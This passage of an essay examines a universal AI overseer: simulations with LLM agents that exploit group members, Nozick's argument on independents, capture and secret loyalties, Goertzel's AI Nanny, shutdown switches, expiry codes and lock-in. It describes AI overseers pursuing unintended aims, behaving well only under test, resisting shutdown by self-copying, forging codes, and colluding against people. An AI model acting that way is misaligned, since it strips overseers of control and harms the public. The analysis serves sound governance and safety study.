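If 30 agents are all to belong to groups that are both attractive and accountable, they need between five and ten centres. With fewer than five, at least one group would have more than seven members, and with more than ten, at least one would have fewer than three. The range depends heavily on how long members are bound:

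| Binding period (rounds) | Largest accountable group | Centres that 30 agents need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 to 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 to 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
| 20 | 3 | exactly 10 |
| 35 | 2 | no number works |

The formula gives 34 rounds as the longest binding period that still allows a group of three. If the period is longer, every group large enough to be worth joining is too large to be accountable. If a round were a month, the limit would be a little under three years, though these values are not estimates for any real agency.

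A universal overseer that nobody can leave corresponds to *α* = 0, where exit can't protect members, whatever the size of the group. If the overseer had thousands of members, letting them leave one at a time would add little protection, since losing one would hardly affect it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that other checks, such as audits, legal penalties, reputation or members leaving together, could keep a larger group accountable.

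The same model gives an idea of how much difference it makes when members leave together. Suppose one centre leads all 30 agents, and every member leaves for good if the centre exploits any of them. The centre would gain about 57 by exploiting all 29 members for five rounds, but would then lose about 92 because it would have to bear the whole fixed cost alone. The threat would therefore deter exploitation in a group more than four times as large as the largest that individual exit could protect. But members whom the centre had treated well would have to give up a cheap service for the sake of the others, so the threat is believable only if the members could quickly start a new group.

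### Thirty agents who could leave

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations with these values to find out whether AI agents would form accountable groups by themselves. Each simulation had 30 agents and 20 binding periods. The language model GPT-6 Luna made every agent's decisions, under instructions to maximise that agent's own payoff. Between periods, exploited members had to leave their groups, and any agent could volunteer to lead a new one. Five runs began with one randomly chosen agent in charge of the other 29, and the other five with every agent independent.

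| Result | Centralised start | Decentralised start |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Exploited delegate-rounds, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from joining groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

After a centralised start, centres exploited their members in slightly more than half of delegate-rounds, where a delegate-round is one ordinary member's experience of one round. Joining groups saved money after both centralised and decentralised starts, but the members got little or none of the gains. After a centralised start, the centres took more than 100 per cent, because the members as a group ended up worse off than they would have been alone. After a decentralised start, the members kept 8.1 per cent and the centres took the rest.

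At least two groups of a viable size existed in 117 of the 200 periods, but the agents never settled into a stable arrangement. Low costs drew agents into large groups of up to 14 members. The centres then exploited their members, who left and formed new groups.

Exit deterred exploitation less than the formula predicts. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave a more capable model, GPT-6 Sol, the same situations that Luna's centres had faced. In groups of three to seven, where the formula predicts no exploitation, Luna began exploiting someone in 20.8 per cent of the situations and Sol in 31.5 per cent. In larger groups, Luna did so in 28 per cent and Sol in 44 per cent, which at least fits the theory's claim that restraint weakens as groups grow.

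The models' written explanations suggest why the threat was weak. In the 440 situations where Sol would have exploited someone and Luna did not, Luna wrote mostly about the higher costs that would follow when members left, while Sol wrote mostly about replacing them. The formula assumes that losing a member is permanent, but in the simulations new members could join and old ones could often return. Agents couldn't see how a centre had treated others, so a centre with a bad record could recruit agents unaware of it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues caution that the explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions.

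The difference between the two kinds of start comes from only five random seeds and one model, so some of it may be chance. Exit was also more reliable in the simulations than it would be in practice, because every victim noticed the exploitation and left. A company might never learn that an overseer had copied its designs. If only a quarter of victims found out and left, the largest accountable group would fall from seven to four. But the people who run a real overseer may have scruples, while the simulated agents had instructions to care only about themselves.

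For an AI overseer, the model's most important omission is the harm that leaving can do to others. In the model, an agent that leaves its group bears any losses itself, but an AI operator that leaves supervision may put everyone at risk. If a single outsider could cause a catastrophe, losing even the smallest member would matter to the overseer, and a threat to leave would be powerful in a group of any size. A member with no grievance could then demand money for staying. The overseer might also find it easier to stop members from leaving than to treat them better.

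### Nozick's independents

The philosopher Robert Nozick considered a similar problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a territory without a government, where people hire private agencies to protect their rights. One agency comes to serve almost everyone, but a few "independents" refuse to join and enforce their own rights. John Locke had held that nobody may be forced to enter civil society. Yet an independent who believes that a client of the agency has robbed him may punish the wrong person. Nozick asks what the agency may do about independents who have not yet harmed anyone. His argument runs roughly as follows:

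1. The agency has no special rights of its own. It may do only what its clients could rightfully do for themselves.
2. People may resist punishment by an unreliable or unfair procedure, or by one they know too little about. The agency may therefore resist on its clients' behalf.
3. It need not wait until an independent has made a mistake, because a fine is no use to a client he has killed.
4. The agency may therefore forbid independents to use procedures on its clients that are too risky, even though a particular independent might never have punished an innocent person.
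5. The ban makes the clients safer at the independents' expense. The clients must compensate any independents whom the ban disadvantages, most simply by giving them free or cheap protection.

The agency would publish a list of procedures it considers reliable, and few people would dare to use any others. But Nozick says the agency may not punish someone merely because it has not yet approved his procedure. If individuals had the right to do this, a criminal who approved of no procedure could punish anyone who tried to punish him. The agency may insist on enough information to judge a procedure, but it must then judge it on its merits.

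Nozick explains the duty to compensate with the case of a driver with epilepsy, who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Others may still forbid him to drive, but because almost everyone drives, the ban puts him at a serious disadvantage. Those who gain from the ban therefore owe him compensation, such as the cost of taxis. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer whose unusually dangerous process threatens his neighbours. Even the driver is owed compensation only for his disadvantage compared with the normal situation, which may be less than his total loss.

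Nozick argues that people may have a right to forbid a dangerous activity only if they compensate the person who gives it up. This is his reply to the objection that they either have a right to forbid it and owe nothing, or have no such right and should stop forbidding it. He adds that they need not bargain for the independent's consent, because paying someone not to endanger you, unlike buying a loaf from a baker, gets you nothing you wouldn't have had if that person didn't exist. The independent may therefore ask for compensation, but not for the most that frightened people would pay. On this view, a member of an AI overseer may not threaten to leave just to make the others pay it to stay.

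### An operator who has harmed no one

Suppose a firm with ten employees runs AI agents on its own servers, has never harmed anyone, and refuses all supervision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick divides outsiders into three classes, and the firm could fall into any of them.

If the firm recklessly lets its agents test computer viruses on the open internet, the overseer may stop it without compensating it. If its agents translate novels and are no more dangerous than supervised ones, the overseer has no grounds to interfere. If its agents repair customers' software and occasionally damage someone else's system by mistake, the overseer may forbid the firm to run them unsupervised, but must compensate it for any disadvantage this causes.

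The overseer may have to monitor an outsider to tell which of these descriptions fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the dominant agency may know only from monitoring them that some outsiders are well behaved. A firm that refused to reveal anything therefore could not rely on its clean record.

Nozick's rule about information suggests a less intrusive demand than constant supervision. The firm could publish the results of tests by auditors it had chosen, without giving the overseer access to its servers or a switch to turn off its agents. If the tests were good enough, the overseer could not ban the agents just because someone else had run the tests. But passing the tests would not prove the agents safe, and their behavior may change later, so the overseer and the firm could disagree in good faith about how much evidence was enough.

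They could also disagree about how much risk justifies a ban. Nozick admits that the natural-rights tradition has no principled way to draw this line. He considers drawing it at a certain level of expected harm, meaning the probability of harm multiplied by its size. By this measure, even a very unlikely AI catastrophe can look intolerable. A one-in-a-million chance per year of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, although the firm would almost certainly never hurt anyone. A ban would be easy to defend if the estimate were reliable, but nobody can measure such a small chance for an AI agent. If the overseer could justify a ban just by imagining a catastrophe, it could ban almost anything.

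The alternative is to let the firm operate and make it pay for any harm it causes. This would work for a broken website but not for a pandemic, because no firm could pay for the harm and many victims would be dead. Nozick's argument therefore supports supervising agents that could cause a catastrophe much more strongly than it supports supervising all agents.

Activities that each carry a small risk can together create a large risk when many firms engage in them. Nozick thinks banning them all would be needlessly strict when some could continue without ill effect. If the members would accept a total annual risk of one in 1,000 from outsiders, and each outsider carried an annual risk of one in 100,000, about a hundred firms could stay outside. But somebody would have to choose which ones, and Nozick concedes that nobody in a society without a central authority is entitled to make that choice.

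If the overseer does require supervision, what it owes the firm depends on how ordinary the forbidden activity is. If most businesses run agents, just as most adults drive, the members might have to pay for the firm's inspections or give it a supervised agent that does the same work. The firm couldn't claim the profits from a customer who insisted on having no inspectors, as long as supervised work left it no worse off than other businesses. If very few people run such agents, the firm is more like the manufacturer with the dangerous process and may be owed nothing. Nozick acknowledges that activities are hard to classify this way, since the manufacturer could say that he is only earning a living, like everyone else.

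A duty to pay would also discourage supervision that costs more than it saves. Suppose inspections would cost the firm $200,000 a year and spare everyone else $50,000 of expected damage. Members might vote for the inspections if they could impose them for nothing, but would not if they had to cover the firm's losses. Compensation would also give outsiders less reason to hide.

Compensation is a weaker answer if the firm objects to being watched at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this part of Nozick's book treats some rights as claims to compensation, so others may override them if they pay. Later, he treats people's rights over their property and labour as rights to decide what happens to that property and labour, which others may not override even if they pay. If the firm's right to run its own computers is of this second kind, it may refuse to be watched, whatever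 sum it is offered.

Nozick's argument also assumes that the dominant agency became dominant without violating anyone's rights, so a developer that had destroyed its rivals' chips could not rely on the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* reports the economist Murray Rothbard's objection that if protection tends naturally towards monopoly, some state should have arisen because people freely subscribed to it, but none has. An article on the libertarian website Mises Wire objects that the argument works only if many people stay outside, because otherwise everyone simply belongs to the same private agency. This is a difficulty for a theory of how states arise, but many agents would probably stay outside an AI overseer.

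The argument is weakest when the outsider is a great power. Nozick describes two groups that each consider their own procedures reliable and the other's very dangerous. He doubts that any procedure would settle the dispute, since each side may prefer fighting to losing. If the United States and China each ran an overseer and distrusted the other's, neither would be the dominant agency, and each could use Nozick's reasoning to justify restraining the other.

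### Changing overseer without leaving oversight

Most countries require drivers to have insurance but let them choose the insurer. A similar rule could require AI operators to place every agent under an approved overseer but let them switch to another. Nozick's state comes close to this because it bars only rival agencies that refuse its supervision, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But it also lets people go without any protector, and an AI scheme that gave operators the same freedom would leave some agents unsupervised.

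A right to change overseer would keep some of the benefit of exit without reducing coverage. A company whose overseer had leaked its secrets could move its agents to a competing overseer without a gap in supervision, and the first overseer would lose the company's fees.

A company might also switch overseers to avoid strict enforcement. If overseers depended on fees, they could compete for companies by scrutinizing them less. Every overseer would therefore have to enforce the same minimum rules, and a second overseer could recheck a random sample of its decisions. The White House accord lets companies choose their overseer but doesn't set minimum rules.

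The turnover that Sol expected could weaken this design too. If every overseer treated its members equally badly, dissatisfied companies would move from one to another, and each overseer would gain about as many members as it lost. Members would need to know how each overseer had treated others, which the simulated agents could not find out. A public register of complaints and their outcomes would help. Having a choice of overseers would help members less if all the overseers relied on the same AI model and shared its faults.

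The rules would also have to set how much notice a company must give before changing overseers. A company that could move at once might escape an investigation, but if it had to wait a long time, its overseer could exploit it in the meantime, as in the model's longer binding periods. One solution is to let the company move immediately but allow the old overseer to finish investigating what happened before the move. The new overseer would keep any emergency restrictions in place until that investigation ended.

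Members could also have a right to move together. A two-thirds vote would transfer all of them, along with the monitoring equipment and records, to a new overseer. This would give members something like the collective threat that deterred a centre with 30 agents. It would also give the most alert members a reason to stay and persuade the others, which would reduce the loss of voice that worried Hirschman. But it would work only if the old overseer could not disable the equipment when it lost the vote.

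Another compromise would let an operator leave supervision entirely if it gave up the means to do serious harm. The 16-chip allowance in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could serve as the limit, though it might have to shrink as software improved. The compromise could also require a departing state to return the models it had received as a member, but it would be hard to check that the state had kept no copies.

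Even if operators had a broad right to change overseers, one body would still have to approve the overseers, set the minimum rules and decide which outsiders are harmless. No operator could opt out of that body. If one government came to control it, that government could withdraw approval from every overseer that resisted, and operators could then choose only among overseers that obeyed.

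## Who directs the overseer and what could limit it

A government that took over the approving body could abuse it using only the power to stop any agent, because people who depend on agents also depend on whoever can stop them. Three things could turn that power against the public. Someone could capture the overseer and use it for ends its founders never intended. An AI overseer could pursue aims that nobody gave it. Or lawful authorities could keep expanding its authority until it governed much more than dangerous agents.

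### Capture by those who direct it

Suppose agents handle a newspaper's billing, printing orders and deliveries, and the staff who used to do this have left. Five days before an election, the overseer's director orders a safety inspection that stops those agents for a week. The paper doesn't appear, even though nobody has arrested an editor or banned an article. Other editors hear about it and may become cautious enough that the director never has to order a second inspection. Outsiders see only that some agents stopped for a safety reason, and they can't check that reason without the overseer's confidential evidence.

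Rulers have usually needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people could refuse or talk to reporters. A ruler with an AI overseer would need far fewer people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the West's efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), also warns of "secret loyalties", which make an AI serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. An overseer with a secret loyalty might do its job properly for years, except that it would ignore the agents of the person who planted the loyalty.

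On 19 November 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that five technology companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*. He said a select few govern the technology "in an almost mediaeval way", with virtually no checks or accountability. This concentration would make an overseer easier to set up, since agreements with five companies could cover most of the world's compute, but also easier to capture, since someone with influence over the five boards could control access to most of it. Many other firms rent these machines to run their own agents, but the owners can still cut them off.

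### Aims nobody gave it

An AI overseer could also become dangerous under an honest director. If engineers trained it to keep the number of incidents low, it could do so by catching dangerous agents, but also by classifying incidents as something else or delaying every agent whose work it found hard to interpret. A campaign to replace the overseer would use agents too, perhaps to write to voters and organise meetings. If the overseer predicted more incidents under its replacement, it could lower the expected number by stopping the campaign's agents, even though nobody had told it to protect its position.

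Tests might not reveal such a tendency. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that training rewards an AI for its behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, and the AI's reasons remain largely unknown. Leading models can also often tell when people are testing them, and sometimes act differently when they can. An overseer might therefore behave well in every test but badly once it had real power. Rendall and colleagues add that apparent success could make people complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have made them complacent about deterrence. None of this shows that an overseer would have such aims, and experts disagree about how likely they are in any advanced AI.

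### A remit that widens

An overseer may need more reach to find hidden agents, but it can be given more rules to enforce without any more reach. A system that already watches every agent can enforce other rules at little extra cost. Suppose the monitoring network costs $20 billion to build, and each new category of forbidden work costs $5 million to add. A parliament that would not spend $20 billion to catch people who use agents to evade tax might well spend $5 million. Publishers could then ask for a rule against copyright infringement, and a health ministry could ask for one against false medical claims.

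Each extension might pass by a lawful vote and do some good. But after ten years, an agency that governments founded to prevent pandemics could be deciding what people may ask their agents to write. Someone who broke one of its lesser rules might lose the agents that ran his business and filed his taxes. Bostrom's argument justifies preventing only acts that nearly everyone condemns, which would rule out most of these extensions. However, the politicians who want an extension would usually judge whether it qualified. Wider powers also make the overseer more tempting to capture.

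### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The most explicit design for a limited AI overseer is the AI Nanny, which Goertzel (2011) proposed in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* as a way to gain time. Like Bostrom, he feared what small groups could do with advanced technology, and he doubted that governments could keep up. He did not want a permanent ban on new technology, but nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably remain friendly to people. A mildly superhuman AI could protect people while they worked out how to bring about a good Singularity, the transformation he expected from far more intelligent machines. It would step down once people were mature enough to do without it.

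The Nanny might be as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, both online and in physical places. It would also control a huge number of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation in people's homes. It would choose its actions to achieve a fixed set of goals, which include:

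- a strong inhibition against changing those goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful goods
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance
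- a duty to stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it may be misreading its goals

These goals limit how long the Nanny rules and how fast it grows, but they hardly limit what it may do. The duty to end shortages could justify running farms and factories. When its term ended, the Nanny would give power to another AI, not back to people. The majority rule would rely on the Nanny's own predictions of how people would vote on plans they had never heard of, which makes it less democratic than it sounds. The duty to prevent threatening technologies could even forbid an off switch, since the Nanny could not carry out its goals once people had switched it off.

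Goertzel argues that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to replace them with selfish ones. This is a fair reply to the fear that the AI's goals will change, but the engineers could also write those goals badly. For that problem, he relies on the Nanny's duty to stay open to suggestions, though he admits that the Nanny might misread that duty too.

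He also considers whether the developers might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. He replies that they would have good reason not to, because anyone who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. This would deter only developers who expected to arouse suspicion. His better suggestion is to have an open, international and democratic community build the Nanny. He also imagines someone finding a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when nobody could undo the mistake, and replies only "Oops." He finds the proposal odious, but compares it to government, which he also considers odious and necessary.

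### Whether a weaker overseer would be safer

The AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly AI. The Nanny is supposed to give people time to solve those problems, but they would have to solve most of them before they could build a safe one.

Goertzel partly answers the objection. He thinks a Nanny that barely changes would be much easier to build than an AI that must preserve its goals each time it redesigns itself. But the objection still seems right that the Nanny would need good goals and would have to interpret them sensibly for up to two centuries, in situations its designers never imagined.

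Most of the objection might not apply to a much weaker overseer. Suppose it has no robots and no duty to cure disease, and can only recognise a few kinds of dangerous agent and pause them for a day. If it misreads its instructions, it stops some harmless agents, and their owners restart them the next day. Its designers would still have to define a few dangerous acts, which is hard, but they would not have to specify everything people value.

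People could also use a moderately capable AI to help solve the control problem. A comment on *The genie knows but doesn't care*, an essay about AI that understands people's wishes without sharing them, outlines this idea and attributes it to others. If an AI cares approximately about what its user intends and does not improve itself explosively, people might use it fairly safely to learn how to control later AIs. Approximate obedience may be good enough in a research assistant whose work people check, but it gives little reason to trust a system that can stop every agent.

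A weak overseer would also struggle against agents more intelligent than itself. Goertzel expected the Nanny to recognise dangerous inventions because it would be like an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. A weak overseer might not have that advantage, so it would have to stop people from creating superior agents, probably by controlling chips for as long as that worked. Human officials would also have to make the difficult decisions, so weakening the AI reduces the danger that it will pursue its own aims but increases the power of the people who direct it.

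### What would hold it to its limits

Members who can leave have some influence over an overseer, but most proposals rely on limits that would bind it even if everyone stayed. The simplest is a narrow charter, which would list the few acts the overseer may prevent and forbid it to interfere with anything else. Forethought suggests similar rules for a single AGI project, such as restricting its right to buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. In the newspaper example, a court could rule that the inspection broke the charter and order the overseer to restart the agents. If the overseer were stronger than the court, compliance would depend on its staff or its programming. Even then, a clear charter would help, because everyone could see when the overseer had broken it and they had reason to resist.

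An expiry date would end the overseer's authority unless its members renewed it. The members could build this into the hardware, for example by making every shut-off device require a new code each month that a group of members must issue together. If they stopped issuing codes, the overseer would lose its power to stop agents, and no one would have to confront it. This would work until the overseer learned to forge the codes or persuaded members to let it replace the devices. In Goertzel's plan, the Nanny would enforce its own expiry date. He also thinks people might relaunch it for another couple of hundred years if they still had no safe way forward, so even a Nanny that obeyed its expiry date might rule for much longer than 200 years.

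A third option is to separate the body that judges agents from the body that stops them. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that a system cannot govern itself, just as a football team cannot referee its own match. He wants an external layer that judges an AI's behaviour as it runs, with its decisions open to inspection. His main target is AI companies. As an illustration, he cites a single press report that OpenAI went ahead with a plan to allow adult content despite objections from its safety staff. An overseer that judged its own conduct would have the same defect and much more power.

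Separate judges would still depend on the enforcers to obey them. One remedy is a shutdown switch that works only when both the judges and the enforcers approve. Nuclear powers have used a related idea in permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues mention that the United States shared information about these devices with the Soviet Union. With such a switch, neither body could shut down the newspaper's agents alone, but either could protect a dangerous agent by refusing to approve its shutdown. The arrangement would therefore prevent some forms of capture and make others easier. If one body became strong enough to replace the switches, the other could not enforce the arrangement.

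Outside inspectors could look for misconduct that the overseer's own staff missed or concealed. Sawaf notes that financial auditors and bank supervisors can see inside the institutions they check, while AI regulators depend on reports and cooperation from the companies. Inspectors would therefore need a legal right to enter the overseer's buildings and examine its systems. They would also need records that the overseer could not alter, since a highly capable AI might give them a convincing but false account. Even with perfect records, inspectors could only expose abuse, and someone else would have to stop it, which by then might require defeating the overseer.

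The last resort is to switch the overseer off. Rendall and colleagues consider it a fallacy that people could always do this to a superintelligence. Being switched off would thwart almost any aim it had, so it would have a strong incentive to prevent it. It could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. An overseer would have an advantage because it would already have authorised connections to data centres everywhere.

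People might also hesitate to use a working off switch. Switching the overseer off could halt hospitals and power grids if agents needed its permission to run. If they could run without it, switching it off would release every dangerous agent it had been holding back. The designers could reduce this problem by keeping a simpler backup ready and practising the changeover to it. Even with a backup, the people at the switch would have to act while they were still stronger than the overseer. Rendall and colleagues share Saklakov's concern that each side might then strike first.

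### The regress of overseers

If no one can trust the first overseer, a second could watch it. But the second must be strong enough to stop the first, and can then misuse the first's power by threatening to shut it down. A third must therefore watch the second, and so on, but nobody watches the last overseer, however long the chain becomes. Sawaf's external layer has the same problem, since outside authorities inspect it and someone has to hold them to account.

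One way to end the chain of overseers is to have its members check one another. Immanuel Kant (1795), in *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, argued that even "a race of devils" could organise a state if they were intelligent. Each devil wants everyone else to obey the law but secretly wants to exempt himself. A good constitution sets these selfish aims against one another, so that the devils behave in public as though they had no such aims. The state then doesn't need a perfectly virtuous guardian at the top.

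Suppose three overseers watch one another, and any two can suspend the third. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of going wrong in a decade, the chance that at least two do so is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single overseer. If all three always went wrong together, the chance would still be 10 per cent. The benefit depends on their independence, and on no overseer becoming strong enough to defeat the other two. They also need a reason to check one another. Three highly capable AIs might do better by making a deal at people's expense, and intelligence, which Kant required of his devils, could make the deal easier to reach.

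In the same text, Kant warned against merging all states into a universal monarchy. He thought laws lose vigour as a government's territory grows, so the monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", stifle the seeds of good and finally collapse into anarchy. He preferred many independent states, although he considered this a state of war unless a federation prevented them from fighting. He hoped for peace through a balance among lively competitors rather than through a despot who weakens everyone.

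An AI despotism might avoid the collapse into anarchy that Kant predicted, which would be bad for the people living under it. Laws presumably lost force in large empires because rulers relied on distant officials, who could be slow, corrupt or disobedient. Software can apply the same rule everywhere at once.

### One project or several

Centralisation may still be worth the danger if it prevents a reckless race. Forethought examines this trade-off for a single Western AGI project. Such a project would concentrate much of the power that a universal overseer would have, and could grow into one.

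A single project would have no Western rivals to race against. The improvement might be modest, however, because teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could also slow separate projects. Rivalry also has some benefits, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and may publish safety research to appear more responsible.

The effect on a race with China is unclear. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might gain a longer lead and use some of that lead to pause before building superintelligence. But the merger could provoke China to centralise its own efforts or blockade Taiwan to cut off the chip supply. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

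Centralisation could improve security because there would be fewer systems to protect and more government money to protect them. But a single project would be a more valuable target and might attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it might have more employees and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought thinks centralisation is more likely to keep models away from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

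It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any of its former rivals, and fewer independent experts could expose its misconduct. It would probably work more closely with the government, and it would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. The founders could require it to let other companies sell access to its models and could add formal checks and balances. Forethought argues that these measures would be easier to reverse than real competition, because the project could survive without them. It asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had enormous power.

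Forethought concludes that centralisation is probably harmful on balance, but calls its note rough and the conclusion very uncertain. A universal overseer that also covered China could end the race that a Western project might intensify, but no foreign rival would remain to resist it. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly could empower dictators within the United States. Some writers instead propose an international monopoly modelled on 1940s plans to put atomic energy under international control, but Rendall and colleagues say it would face some of the same obstacles.

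### Whether secure power corrupts

Herd defends concentrated power on the unusual ground that competing for power makes people worse and holding it securely would probably improve them. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have little to fear and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Since most people wish others more good than ill, Herd expects most such rulers to produce good results eventually. He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 per cent if one of the people most likely to gain control does so.

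His opponent in a published debate replies that rulers have generally treated people worst when the difference in power was greatest. King Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, though his character was the same in both cases. A ruler with superintelligence might not need the wealth Leopold wanted from the Congo, but the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, and that did not protect them. The opponent also expects rulers to choose AIs that flatter them, so nobody would correct their mistakes.

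The historical evidence favours Herd's opponent, though no ruler has ever been as secure as the one Herd imagines. Herd admits his psychological evidence is indirect and that malevolent people are more common in positions of power. He prefers one owner mainly because he fears one of many owners would strike first. His opponent thinks defences will keep up with weapons. Neither wants to build obedient superintelligence if people can avoid it.

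Limits such as courts, votes and expiry dates keep an overseer's director insecure, and Herd thinks insecurity is what makes powerful people dangerous. A director strong enough to resist dismissal but still afraid of it might therefore behave worse than one with either much less power or complete security. The founders could reduce this danger by making it safer to leave office than to try to stay. For example, they could guarantee a director who stepped down on time a pension, and a fair trial if charges followed.

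## Whether a universal overseer would become permanent

Even if every director left office on time, the overseer might remain permanently. Its founders could misjudge how much harm it would do, and nobody could correct their mistake later. Writers on the long-term future call this problem lock-in.

### What lock-in means

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) say that a feature of the world locks in when its long-run outcome goes from being uncertain to having far fewer likely possibilities. Human extinction is one example. They worry most about global value lock-in, in which everyone with power holds values from a small part of the earlier range and is very unlikely ever to adopt others. An overseer could cause this by keeping anyone with different values from gaining power.

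EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines lock-in more simply, as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". But if an overseer's AI could rewrite its own charter on any day, and its designers made sure it would never want to, it is unclear whether that charter can be altered. The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* handles this case better, because the charter will predictably stay the same. As Finnveden and colleagues admit, though, their definition does not distinguish a dictator's rash decree from the settled view of a thoughtful society that would still listen to a good argument.

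An institution can be durable without being locked in. The United States Constitution has been in force since 1789, but Americans have amended it 27 times and could replace it. Members can also depend on an overseer without being locked in. If hospitals can't run their agents without the overseer's permission, they depend on it, but they could stop once somebody had built a replacement. The price of moving to the replacement is the switching cost. If new shut-off devices for every data centre cost $50 billion, members might tolerate a poor overseer for years and pay to switch only when the overseer became unbearable.

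Some writers also use "lock-in" for high switching costs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies the term to choices that become difficult to reverse because of sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, distinguishes lock-in, which makes an alternative unattainable, from past choices that may only make it more expensive.

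Finnveden and colleagues are interested in lock-in that lasts at least millions of years. An overseer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending each year would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century and a 37 per cent chance of surviving a millennium, but practically no chance of surviving a million years. For an even chance of lasting that long, its yearly chance of ending would have to be about one in 1.4 million. Claims about much shorter lock-in still matter, because even a thousand years of a bad overseer would be terrible.

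### How AI could preserve a goal

Finnveden and colleagues assume that AGI exists and can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that AGI could preserve a detailed set of goals without loss, that institutions run by AGI could carry out those goals faithfully, and that a sufficiently dominant institution could prevent anyone from disrupting it.

The first step is mostly about storage. Writing preserves only a little of what the writer thought, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem created by a new technology. An AI that had learned the founders' views in detail could answer such questions, and people could store the whole AI. They could protect it from errors by keeping several copies and following the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption at a given point, the majority is wrong there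 about 0.03 per cent of the time with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five. An earthquake could destroy all the copies in one building, so the institution would spread them around the world.

Carrying out the goals is harder, because nobody has yet solved alignment. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only an easier version of this problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods because it would have no competitors to keep up with. The AI would also have to keep its goals while learning about a changing world, and learning might alter them. The institution could guard against this by:

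- starting a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision and telling it only what it needs to know
- giving the evidence to many copies in different orders, to see whether they reach the same answer
- having less experienced copies supervise those that have worked for a long time
- keeping every copy away from any argument that made earlier copies change their minds

An institution that feared change enough could forbid philosophy, or even halt technological progress, to keep its AI from facing situations its founders had not considered.

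For the third step, Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution with uncontested military and economic power. It could use nuclear power or stored energy to survive volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts that darkened the sky. To survive its enemies, it would have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength or leaving for another star. In the extreme case, it could assign an AI to watch each person.

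Finnveden and colleagues say an institution could afford to have AI watch every person, though not at 2022 prices. They put the cost of renting computing power comparable to a human brain at about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year for each person watched. For eight billion people, the total is about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output at the time. But they note that the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the cost would fall a hundredfold, to $876 per person a year, in between eight and 26 years. They also think the institution would need far less surveillance than this.

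### What ended past regimes

No government has lasted anything like a million years, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that the usual causes of collapse may not apply to an institution run by AI.

A world government would face no foreign threats, which have brought down many states. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years, and Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also change a state without conquering it, as when Japan, which had almost given up guns, rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A universal overseer would be free of foreign threats only if no strong state stayed outside it. AI could make it safer for states to unite by letting them design a shared enforcer that none of them could later corrupt.

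Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors may want something else. An AI doesn't age, and if one copy is destroyed another can replace it. It's uncertain how much this would matter. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, apparently because most dictators fall for other reasons.

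New technology can change people's values or give power to people with different ones. Agriculture probably made societies more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. An AI institution could escape this threat once people had invented every important technology, or earlier if it was so far ahead that no invention could allow a weak group to overpower it. But new technology could still bring the institution's goals into conflict. Suppose it aimed to stay in power, obey the public and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new way of communicating led most people to want the institution gone, it would have to give up one of these goals.

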